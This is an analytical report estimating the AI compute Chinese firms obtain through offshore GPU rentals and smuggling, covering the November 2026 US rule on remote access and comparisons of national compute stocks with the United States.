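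The Tencent deal, from December 2025, had gone further, since Tan describes a concluded contract. Its price works out to $80,000 per chip, compared with about $69,000 for the Aolani hardware. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Aolani's is the value of the equipment, while Tencent is paying for access to equipment that someone else owns, houses and powers. If Tencent's contract runs for five years, it costs about $1.80 per chip per hour.

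INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, has by far the smallest of the three counted clusters, but its use is the best documented. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was using the Indonesian chips remotely to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan argues that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Taken literally, that means a new model would require at least 100 times as many, or 230,000 Blackwells. That is about 575,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, and no reported lease comes near it. Tan's standard may be right for the largest American training runs, but it is too high for judging whether a rented cluster could have trained a strong Chinese model.

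For Alibaba and for ByteDance's Oracle lease, the reports give the location of the compute but not the amount. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance "seem to have primarily relied" on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. If so, the two companies depend on rented chips more than a count of their chips in China would suggest. Some of Alibaba's capacity may come from Megaspeed, so a new report of Alibaba training in Malaysia could describe GPUs already counted in the Megaspeed figures.

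According to Tan, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. These attempts are weaker evidence of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, because some of the entities may never have got access, and any that did could have rented as little as eight GPUs for a week.

### From a reserved chip to a training run

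Before a reserved chip can train anything, the operator has to receive it, install it in a building with enough electricity and cooling, connect it to the others and test the whole cluster. Supermicro's 80,000 diverted GPUs would have needed an estimated total of more than 100 megawatts. At that rate, Aolani would need about 45 megawatts for 36,000 B200s. A power shortage could delay the project even after the chips arrived.

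Forecasts of regional growth are an even less direct measure of the compute Chinese companies can use. Tan cites a projection that the data center market in Southeast Asia will exceed $30 billion by 2030. The largest US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Tan expects much of this capacity to serve Chinese customers. Even if that is right, a data center that opens in 2028 could not have helped train a model released in 2026.

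A lease should count toward a model only from the date the chips started running, a date that reports often leave out. Tencent's December 2025 contract, for example, can't explain the performance of a model the company finished that autumn.

Chips running in offshore data centers may not be training models. ByteDance has a vast TikTok audience outside China, and it makes sense to serve those users from nearby data centers. Some of its GPUs in Malaysia may therefore generate text and video for foreign customers or choose the next clip in their feeds. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad also discourage companies from using offshore clusters for work that depends on their Chinese users' records. A cluster may switch between training and serving users from one week to the next, so an inspection would show only what it was doing that day.

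The contracts contain little information about how the chips are used, because a customer pays for chips and time and rarely has to tell the operator what it is computing. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, although Tan points out that they have the technical means to do so. Researchers therefore have to estimate the split between training and serving from what the customer does elsewhere.

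### Why Washington treated the rentals as lawful

US export law was written for objects, software and technical knowledge that move from one country to another, but a GPU in Indonesia doesn't move when a company in Shanghai uses it. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. As a result, US export controls did not stop data centers from serving customers in countries where exporters could not ship the chips, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

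BIS similarly did not consider a program exported if a foreign user ran it on an American server but could not download it. These positions date from years when the typical customer wanted storage or business software. By 2025 they also applied to a company that had reserved thousands of the most powerful GPUs for five years.

BIS could have intervened without a new law, because it can attach conditions to chip export licenses, including conditions on who may use the chips remotely. The Biden administration took limited steps in that direction with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Tan described the rentals as "perfectly legal", even in data centers inside the United States.

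### The arguments for and against allowing rentals

The basic argument for restricting rentals is that if a Chinese lab with 15,000 B200s is dangerous enough to justify a ban on selling them, the lab shouldn't be allowed to use the same chips remotely. Some military applications, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on site, but training a model or analyzing intelligence does not. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman behind the main bill on the subject, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls.

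Supporters of restrictions also argue on commercial grounds that cheap access to the best chips helps Chinese competitors catch up with American developers, who have invested billions of dollars in their models. Nvidia opposes the restrictions, arguing that developers who use American chips remain tied to American technology. Both effects seem real, since Chinese labs continue to build on Nvidia's products where they can get them and use them to train models that compete with American ones.

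Tan notes that cutting off rentals would make licensed chip sales a better bargaining tool, because Beijing would have fewer alternatives. But Washington can cut them off only once, and acting early might waste a threat that would be more useful in a crisis. China might also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, though American tariffs were part of the reason. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, which the US defense industry depends on.

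Others defend the rentals as a source of intelligence. US law lets the government collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers, so a Chinese lab that trains on an American cloud may reveal something about its abilities. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries because Washington can see less there, which weakens this argument. A lease with Oracle may have considerable intelligence value, but the US government has less access to information from an Indonesian operator with no American parent.

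Data center operators would also have to find out who really owns each customer, and those that found this too expensive might turn to Chinese hardware. Southeast Asian governments would lose investment and resent American rules about data centers in their countries. The threat of a switch to Chinese chips was not very credible in 2026, because China's chipmakers had few to spare for export, but it would become more credible as their production grew.

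### The rule of November 19, 2026

In November 2026 the administration restricted the rentals through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, and comments are due by January 19, 2027.

The rule controls the supply of chips and does not treat renting as an export. A supplier needs a license to export or re-export an advanced chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows the chip is going to a data center that will give Chinese-headquartered customers more than a set amount of computing power. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a supplier can't protect itself just by not asking. The same restriction applies to customers from Macau and from the other countries under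 a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips serving such customers. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold, as do 300 to 330 B200s, depending on the version. INF Tech's cluster is about seven times the threshold, Tencent's 45 times and the planned Aolani cluster about 110 times.

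A company could try to avoid a threshold by staying just under it in many places. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing power of linked data centers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes as sites that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. A company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, but chips at different sites can't easily work on one training run. They would be more useful for experiments or for serving users.

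If a data center buys GPUs for European customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, its owner or operator also needs a license for that change, even if they had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips that a supplier builds into a foreign-made server. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply here.

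BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Washington can approve or refuse licenses as relations with Beijing change, which preserves some of the leverage that opponents of restrictions feared losing. Case-by-case review also makes the effect on Chinese compute very hard to predict. Depending on how strict BIS is, most of the leases could survive or nearly all the large ones could end.

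### Existing leases and the recommender exemption

Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that has all the GPUs it needs and a customer committed for five more years. By early December 2026, the deadline had not forced any existing lease to end.

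The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website displays. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. But a GPU that ranks videos can also train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption will need some way to check what its customer is running, and most operators have avoided checking.

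Enforcing the rule is difficult for the same reasons as stopping smuggling. Tan, writing before the rule, warned that customers could hide behind shell companies, disguise their location with private networks or spread their work over several clusters. Data centers and exporters must now run what BIS calls robust checks on customers, including for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A front company that can deceive a server maker's compliance staff may also deceive a cloud provider's, but a tenant that uses thousands of GPUs for years is easier to investigate than a buyer who disappears after one delivery.

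### Licenses for five countries

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even without a Chinese customer. BIS chose these countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The exemption for American buyers depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

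The rule's country license and data center restriction affect the known leases differently. New GPUs for an Indonesian or Malaysian operator need a country license, and the data center restriction also applies if they will serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Oracle, as an American company, can ship GPUs to Johor without the country license, but it still needs approval to use them for ByteDance above the threshold. Only the data center restriction affects Tencent's lease in Japan, because Japan isn't one of the five countries that require the license.

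The country licenses will probably curb smuggling more than rentals. A front company in Malaysia that used to buy servers freely now has to apply to the US government, which can ask whether it has a facility to house them. Commerce has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and sanctions on the companies involved.

These measures will affect future models. Every Chinese model released by early December 2026 was developed when, under the usual reading of the law, its developer could legally rent as much compute abroad as it could afford.

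### Whether the earlier leases were legal

Commerce now seems to question that reading. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely.

The disagreement is probably about how broadly to read the 2023 license requirement. In the new rule, BIS describes that requirement as covering chips that exporters send abroad "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Malaysian operator buys 10,000 GPUs because ByteDance has reserved them, one could argue that they were for ByteDance, and needed a license, from the start. BIS used the same word in its guidance of May 31, 2026. It added that, "until further notice", genuine data center operators did not have to stop using their chips because of the guidance.

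The operators have a strong argument that the 2023 requirement did not cover these leases. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing was outside its regulations, and it let large, widely reported leases go ahead for years. If the requirement had already covered them, the new restriction on data centers would have been largely unnecessary. Wiley's lawyers take the conventional view that remote access was allowed before the rule, and say the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

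If Commerce pressed its interpretation in court and won, some compute that now counts as lawfully rented would count as obtained in breach of export law, though the amount of computing the Chinese labs did would not change. Operators could face penalties for past purchases, and companies might become more secretive, leaving few reports of new leases.

### Reactions in Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access had been long in coming. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Jensen Huang. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign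 Relations told Stan.

The two departments had disagreed in public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Trump said he understood both sides. He left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Because BIS will decide on licenses case by case, this disagreement may matter as much as the rule's wording.

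Law firms advised data center operators to check immediately who owns their customers, and Morrison Foerster suggested that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also urged companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites, both of which could still change. Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments to four of the five listed countries, which could reduce new capacity there sooner than the licensing process does.

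### Data centers in the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

The rule does not cover American data centers. BIS regulates exports, and a GPU that Nvidia sells to a company in Texas has not been exported, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. A Chinese lab can therefore rent from a data center in the United States, and a Chinese-owned firm there can buy chips. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably use American data centers but notes that there is much less information about this than about Southeast Asia.

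He also warned that restricting only foreign data centers would push Chinese customers toward American ones. The greater risk of surveillance there has put them off so far, but a lab that loses 15,000 GPUs in Japan may accept that risk if the alternative is not training. China's rented compute could then move to the United States without shrinking much, and estimates based on Southeast Asian data centers would miss it.

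Closing this gap would take an act of Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access, so that BIS could require licenses for cloud services in the United States and abroad. Providers that broke the rules could face civil and criminal penalties. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 as part of a larger package but stalled in the Senate. Lawler introduced a new version in 2025, which the House has also passed.

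The act had not become law by mid-November 2026. Cloud companies and foreign governments are wary of giving BIS such broad powers over an international service. ABC News reported that senators have also been working on other bills, including proposals to track AI chips after their sale and to let Congress review licenses for China. Even if the Senate passed the act, American data centers could keep serving Chinese customers until BIS used its new authority to write a rule against it.

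## Estimating rented compute and adding up the national total

The three reported offshore leases with a known chip count would together provide about 133,000 H100e. The two main public estimates of all the compute Chinese companies rent abroad are about five and eight times as large. The difference consists of leases that are unreported or whose size is unreported, so the total depends mostly on how an estimator accounts for them.

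### Scaling up the reported deals

In spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria estimated for ChinaTalk that Chinese companies were renting about 1.03 million H100e of compute abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He listed the clusters that Chinese companies were known or thought to use abroad and gave each a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range was narrow because reporters had counted its GPUs. ByteDance's lease from Oracle in Johor added the most uncertainty because no count exists. He added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and for American, European and other Asian data centers, where he relied on tender documents and other reports. He then multiplied the sum by a factor to account for undiscovered leases and ran the calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation.

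That last factor plays the same role as the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, and nobody has measured it either. A large lease should be easier to discover than a smuggling ring, because leasing was lawful and a large lease involves a landlord, a power supply and usually a bank. This is less true of small leases. Zakaria heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds (smaller companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) for access, but he could not find out how many neoclouds agreed. If most did, his estimate could be much too low.

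Starting from reported deals also gives little weight to rentals inside the United States, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers probable but poorly documented.

### Subtracting from all the chips sold

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started instead from global chip sales. Chip makers sold about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 through 2025, by Epoch AI's count. King subtracted the chips that went to China or to companies that don't rent out computing power, which left about 16 million. American frontier labs had reserved about 5 million of those, leaving 11 million. After sorting through the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other", King arrived at about 9 million H100e that cloud companies could rent to the public.

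Nine million is a ceiling because it includes everything available to rent, regardless of who rents it. The subtraction would give the same result even if Chinese companies rented nothing. For them to use the full amount, every other customer that trains or runs models on a public cloud, including banks, universities, drug companies and startups, would have to give up its GPUs.

The cost would also be hard to hide in the accounts of listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Tencent's lease in Japan works out to about $6,400 a year per H100e if the lease runs for five years. At that price, 9 million H100e would cost $58 billion a year.

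Some of the 9 million may be inside China. A server that a front company in Thailand bought and sent to Shenzhen looks like a sale to a Thai customer, so King's remainder probably includes smuggled chips. The figure also counts only chips sold by the end of 2025, so it is not an upper limit for late 2026, when cloud companies had many more.

King's other figure, about 670,000 H100e of Chinese rentals, is more useful. It is based on press reports, company announcements and earnings calls, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. King calls it a lower bound, but the true number could be lower. King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" a sizable amount of compute in Malaysia, so the figure may include clusters that were not yet running. The low end of Zakaria's range is also 70,000 H100e below King's figure.

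### A later count and a check against power supply

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, the think tank that also estimated China's smuggled chips, calculated that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100e of foreign compute for that year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) took the figure from the South China Morning Post.

The difference in dates weakens this apparent confirmation of Zakaria's 1.03 million. If Chinese companies already rented that much in the spring, the total hardly grew in a year of rapid construction. More likely, some of the capacity Zakaria counted had not yet been built, and the true figure for early 2026 was closer to King's.

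Johor, the Malaysian state where much of this construction is happening, had less than 400 megawatts of contracted data center capacity at the end of 2023. It now has more than 2,300, according to Structure Research figures cited in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. If Zakaria's 1.03 million H100e were all B200s, there would be about 410,000 GPUs. They would need about 500 to 800 megawatts at the 1.25 to 1.9 kilowatts per GPU used above for smuggled servers.

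A third of Johor's contracted capacity could therefore house the whole amount, and many of the leases are elsewhere. This makes an estimate of a million plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the contracts also cover unfinished buildings and ordinary servers.

### The national stock

Zakaria's figures for the four sources add up to about 2.8 million H100e:

| Source | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
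| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| **Visible compute** | **1,364,000** | |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Hidden compute** | **1,478,000** | |
| **Total** | **2,842,000** | 1.8–4.8 million |

Hidden compute makes up slightly more than half of the total, which is 2.1 times the visible stock. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips replaces Zakaria's 452,000, the total rises to 3.05 million, or 2.2 times the visible stock.

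If visible compute is held at 1,364,000, the multiplier ranges from 1.6 to 3.5. The low end uses the lowest figures for smuggling and rental, both Zakaria's. The high end uses the highest, Epoch AI's 1.6 million smuggled and Zakaria's 1.8 million rented. Both estimates would have to be far off in the same direction to reach either end, so the 90% interval would be narrower, from about 1.8 to 3.1. This interval assumes independent errors, lognormal distributions for both estimates, and Epoch AI's range for smuggling.

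The errors in the smuggling and rental estimates are probably not fully independent. Both estimates include a guess about undiscovered activity, and an analyst who guesses too high for smuggling may do the same for rentals. The true amounts, however, may move in opposite directions, because a lab that can rent all the GPUs it wants has less reason to buy smuggled ones.

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total, but those figures are the sums of the low ends and the high ends of its four component ranges. If the errors are independent, a 90% interval would be closer to 2.2 to 3.9 million.

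The multiplier is higher for training alone, because much of the visible stock is poorly suited to it. China's lawfully imported A100s, A800s and H800s total only about 217,000 H100e. If labs could train only on these and on hidden chips, hidden compute would make the pool nearly eight times as large. Counting Huawei's 910Cs as training chips lowers the multiple to about three. Both multiples are too high if some rented GPUs serve foreign users instead of training models.

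The rented pool's distance from China doesn't prevent labs from using it for large training runs if each run stays in one cluster, though Zakaria himself thought it probably would.

### Overlaps, planned clusters and weaker chips

The national total may count Megaspeed's missing GPUs twice, as both smuggled and rented. They add about 178,000 H100e to the smuggling estimate at the midpoint of Epoch AI's assumptions, after its adjustments for false reports and undetected cases. But they may be running in Malaysia for Alibaba, whose Southeast Asian projects Zakaria already counts as rented. If so, removing them from the smuggling estimate would lower the total from 3.05 million to about 2.87 million and the multiplier from 2.2 to 2.1.

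Rental deals can also overlap. A cluster may have a landlord, an operator, a hardware supplier and a tenant, and reporters may describe it under any of their names. An analyst who lists the tenant's lease and the operator's expansion as separate projects counts the same cluster twice.

Planned clusters could be a larger source of error. ByteDance's Aolani cluster alone would account for 9% of Zakaria's rental estimate, and his factor for undiscovered leases magnifies any mistake in counting these clusters.

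Errors in the figure for domestic chips affect the multiplier in the opposite direction. Zakaria counts a Huawei Ascend 910C as 0.77 H100e, but Epoch AI puts Huawei's most powerful chip, the newer Ascend 950, at roughly half an H100. If the 910C is also worth only half an H100, the estimate for China's 650,000 of them falls by 174,000 H100e. This lowers the national total and makes hidden compute a larger share of it.

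| Assumption | Visible, millions of H100e | Total, millions of H100e | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zakaria's figures | 1.36 | 2.84 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 1.36 | 3.05 | 2.2 |
| King's 670,000 for rented chips | 1.36 | 2.49 | 1.8 |
| Half of Zakaria's rented chips not yet running | 1.36 | 2.33 | 1.7 |
| Ascend 910C worth half an H100 | 1.19 | 2.67 | 2.2 |

The multiplier stays between 1.7 and 2.2 under all of these changes. A multiplier of around two is therefore more reliable than either of the estimates behind it, though it would be too high if both hidden sources were much smaller than analysts believe.

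### The total at the end of 2026

The Institute for Progress expects China's total to reach 4.6 million H100e by the end of 2026. If 22% of that is smuggled and another million is rented, about 2.6 million H100e are visible, and the multiplier is 1.8. On these figures, hidden compute is still growing, but more slowly than visible compute.

That growth in visible compute is hard to explain, however, because it would have to exceed 1.2 million H100e in a year, starting from Zakaria's 1.36 million. The institute itself estimates, in a figure the Hudson Institute cites, that Huawei will make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or at most 400,000 H100e. Smaller Chinese chipmakers supplied a total of about 200,000 H100e over all the years Zakaria covers.

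Licensed H200s could fill the gap, but most were still in Hong Kong in November. If the institute counted 600,000 chips waiting there, the visible stock in use is closer to 2 million H100e and the multiplier is 2.0.

Nanos and colleagues give a much higher smuggling figure of 1.5 gigawatts' worth of chips, or 1.4 to 2.1 million H100e. Combining it with the institute's figures for visible and rented compute gives a multiplier of 1.9 to 2.2, a smaller change than one might expect.

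### Estimating the stock from demand

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing China's AI industry does and worked out how many chips that would take. His total was also 2.8 million H100e. He and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished, so the match is surprising at first sight.

Corvino began with inference, estimating that serving all users takes 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Businesses that connect their software to AI models account for about 50,000 of this, the largest single category. To get that figure, he used OpenAI's data on its heaviest business customers to estimate the total for American companies, then assumed that China's usage was 40% as high. Recommendation systems take another 30,000. He assigned 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial systems, the number he trusts least. Some 300 million casual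 chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e because their questions are short.

Chips that serve users are not busy all the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep capacity in reserve for peaks. Corvino assumed they are busy 55% of the time. On that assumption, China needs about 431,000 H100e to serve users.

He estimated that training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year across large and small labs, state institutions, and specialized models for video and driving. He assumed that a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilization, or 2,336 hours. Dividing the total by those hours gives a training pool of about 128,000 H100e. Adding the inference chips brings the total to roughly 558,000 H100e, which he considers the minimum China must have.

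The last step is by far the largest. Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's whole fleet is in use at any moment, and divided by that share:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

He based the 20% fleet utilization on conversations with experts and commonly cited ranges, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. A rate of 10% gives 5.6 million, and 30% gives 1.9 million. Almost any supply estimate would fall within that range, so the agreement at 2.8 million proves little. A rate of 15%, which is no less defensible than 20%, would give 3.7 million.

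The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines fleet utilization as the share of all purchased chips that are "doing anything at a given moment". He should therefore divide the number of chips actually running by that share, but his 558,000 already includes time when inference chips are idle and months when training clusters are. Without that idle time, 237,000 H100e are serving users and about 34,000, averaged over the year, are training models. Dividing their sum by 20% gives only 1.4 million H100e, about the size of the visible stock.

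The original 2.8 million could still be correct if the 20% instead means the share of chips that operators have put into service. But then about 2.2 million H100e would be in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. So many unused chips would be hard to reconcile with the shortages that visitors to Chinese labs describe in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, or with buyers paying triple the earlier price for a smuggled server.

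The training estimate is also partly circular. Corvino took the GPU-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and multiplied them by 1.5, because he believes Chinese labs understate their compute. He may be right, but the estimate assumes this, so it is not independent evidence for it.

Corvino's projections for 2026 show that demand and chip numbers are only loosely connected. Worldwide use of AI, measured in tokens, has grown about fivefold a year. If inference in China grew at that rate, his method would imply a stock of about 11 million H100e by the end of 2026, more than twice what the Institute for Progress expects. If inference only doubled, the method would imply about 5 million. The gap between the 11 million figure and the Institute's forecast could mean that Chinese demand grew more slowly, or that labs got more work out of each chip.

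### China's official capacity figures

The Chinese government publishes its own totals in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Chinese statistics on AI capacity usually count 16-bit operations. An H100 performs about a thousand trillion of these per second, so one exaflop equals about 1,000 H100e. If officials counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, one exaflop would equal about 500 H100e.

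| Date | Official AI capacity, exaflops | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| End of July 2026 | Over 2,450 | 2.5 million | 1.2 million |

The first figure comes from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader cited in a comment on Zakaria's article. The other two, from the industry ministry and the state planning commission, appear in ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026).

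The 16-bit reading fits the independent counts fairly well. Excluding rented chips, which are outside the country, Zakaria estimates 1.8 million H100e, compared with the official 1.6 million for the end of 2025. The industry ministry reported that capacity grew 177% in the year to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 3.7 million H100e by December. The Institute for Progress's total is 3.6 million, excluding the million H100e it counts as rented.

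This agreement supports the estimates of how much compute is inside China, but not the estimates of how much was smuggled. The official figure of 1.6 million for 2025 lies between Zakaria's visible stock (1.36 million) and the same stock with smuggled chips included (1.8 million). Reselling smuggled GPUs is legal in China, so data center operators have little reason to leave them out of their reports to the ministry. Officials may also count old or weak chips that Zakaria left out.

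Comparing the official figures is risky because they come from three agencies. The ministry's growth rate implies about 790 exaflops in June 2025, so capacity would have doubled in the following six months. If the figures refer to 16-bit performance, this would have required about 800,000 H100e of new chips, nearly as much as Zakaria credits to all Chinese chipmakers over several years. A difference in definitions is a more likely explanation than a sudden wave of smuggling.

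*China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, 2026) compared an official figure with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The article includes the caveat that the two are not directly comparable. The ratio has little to do with hidden compute, because the Top500 covers machines built mainly for scientific work whose owners choose to submit results, and most AI data centers never appear in it.

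### Comparison with the United States

The US government publishes no national compute total because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways. Any total therefore has to rely on ownership estimates. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese customers owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

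| At the end of 2025 | Millions of H100e |
|---|---|
| Five largest American owners | Over 14 |
| Google alone | About 5 |
| China, visible and hidden | 2.8 |
| China, visible only | 1.4 |

The five American companies therefore owned about ten times China's visible stock and about five times its total including hidden compute. Even that total was smaller than Google's alone. The fivefold ratio slightly overstates the American advantage in usable compute, because the American total includes chips that Oracle and others rent to Chinese customers. But even if the American companies owned every chip that Zakaria counts as rented, excluding those chips from the American total would lower the ratio only to about 4.6.

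The United States added far more compute than China did in 2026. The Institute for Progress puts American output for the year at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, according to the Hudson Institute. That is about 17 million H100e, nearly four times the total the institute expects China to have at the end of the year, including smuggled and rented chips. If the world's stock grew by roughly that amount, China's share would be about an eighth, including hidden compute.

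ServerNews reports that the institute also gives the United States a roughly 16-fold lead in compute for training. This must refer to the narrower pool of compute that each country uses for training, to which China's H20s and many of its domestic chips add little. If the ratio covered total stocks, the United States would have 16 times China's 4.6 million H100e, or 74 million, about twice what the whole world would own by these estimates. Understanding AI cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, which is believable because Google had almost twice China's total a year earlier.

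National totals also don't show how many chips work together. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggled chips do little to close that gap if dealers scatter them among dozens of small operators. A rented campus in Malaysia could close more of it, because all its GPUs can work on the same training run.

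Data center power is a poor basis for estimating how many AI chips China has, although the country looks much stronger by this measure. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026, an American lead of only about 2.3 to 1. These figures include buildings full of ordinary servers, and a megawatt produces less computing with older chips than with Blackwells. Published estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15.

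In October, before the November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's compute would nearly double to 8.8 million H100e in 2027, with remote access growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. Since the rule, data center operators with Chinese tenants have reportedly tried to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. The forecast for rented compute now looks too high unless Washington licenses most of the large leases or Chinese companies move to American data centers.

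## Working out what one lab could have trained

Chinese companies had access to roughly 3 million H100e in early 2026, but no single lab could train a model on more than a small part of that. The chips belong to cloud companies, internet groups, universities, ministries and dozens of competing AI developers. What one lab could have trained depends on which chips it controls, how many of them are in one networked cluster, how many it can spare from serving users, and for how long.

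A lab can use both the chips it owns and those it leases once they are running, but how many it can train on also depends on their type. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Huawei's chips were scarce, and developers often complained that its software was unstable and poorly documented. Many Chinese teams therefore run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia GPUs for large training runs, so the number of chips a lab has for training is closer to its Nvidia count than to its total.

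A lab can't easily combine distant clusters, so one with 4,000 GPUs at each of three sites can use only 4,000 for its largest training run. It may also need those chips to serve users. On July 19, 2026, three days after releasing Kimi K3, its largest model, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. It said it would put all its existing compute into serving current subscribers, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？* (2026). Taken literally, that left no compute for training a successor, however many chips Moonshot had.

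### Calculating from the chips

With those quantities in hand, the calculation takes one line:

training operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Suppose a lab has 5,000 B200s free for 90 days. They count as about 12,500 H100e, and an H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the run uses 35% of that peak speed, the result is:

12,500 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations

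DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the usual comparison. DeepSeek disclosed that training it took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, and ChinaTalk based its national estimate of training on that figure. The training used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of what the 5,000 B200s could perform, and those B200s could repeat it in nine days.

The same formula gives these results for the clusters in the reported leases:

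| Cluster | H100e | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s, DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 |
| INF Tech, about 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| Worked example, 5,000 B200s | 12,500 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Tencent in Japan, 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 31 |
| ByteDance's planned Aolani lease, 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 73 |

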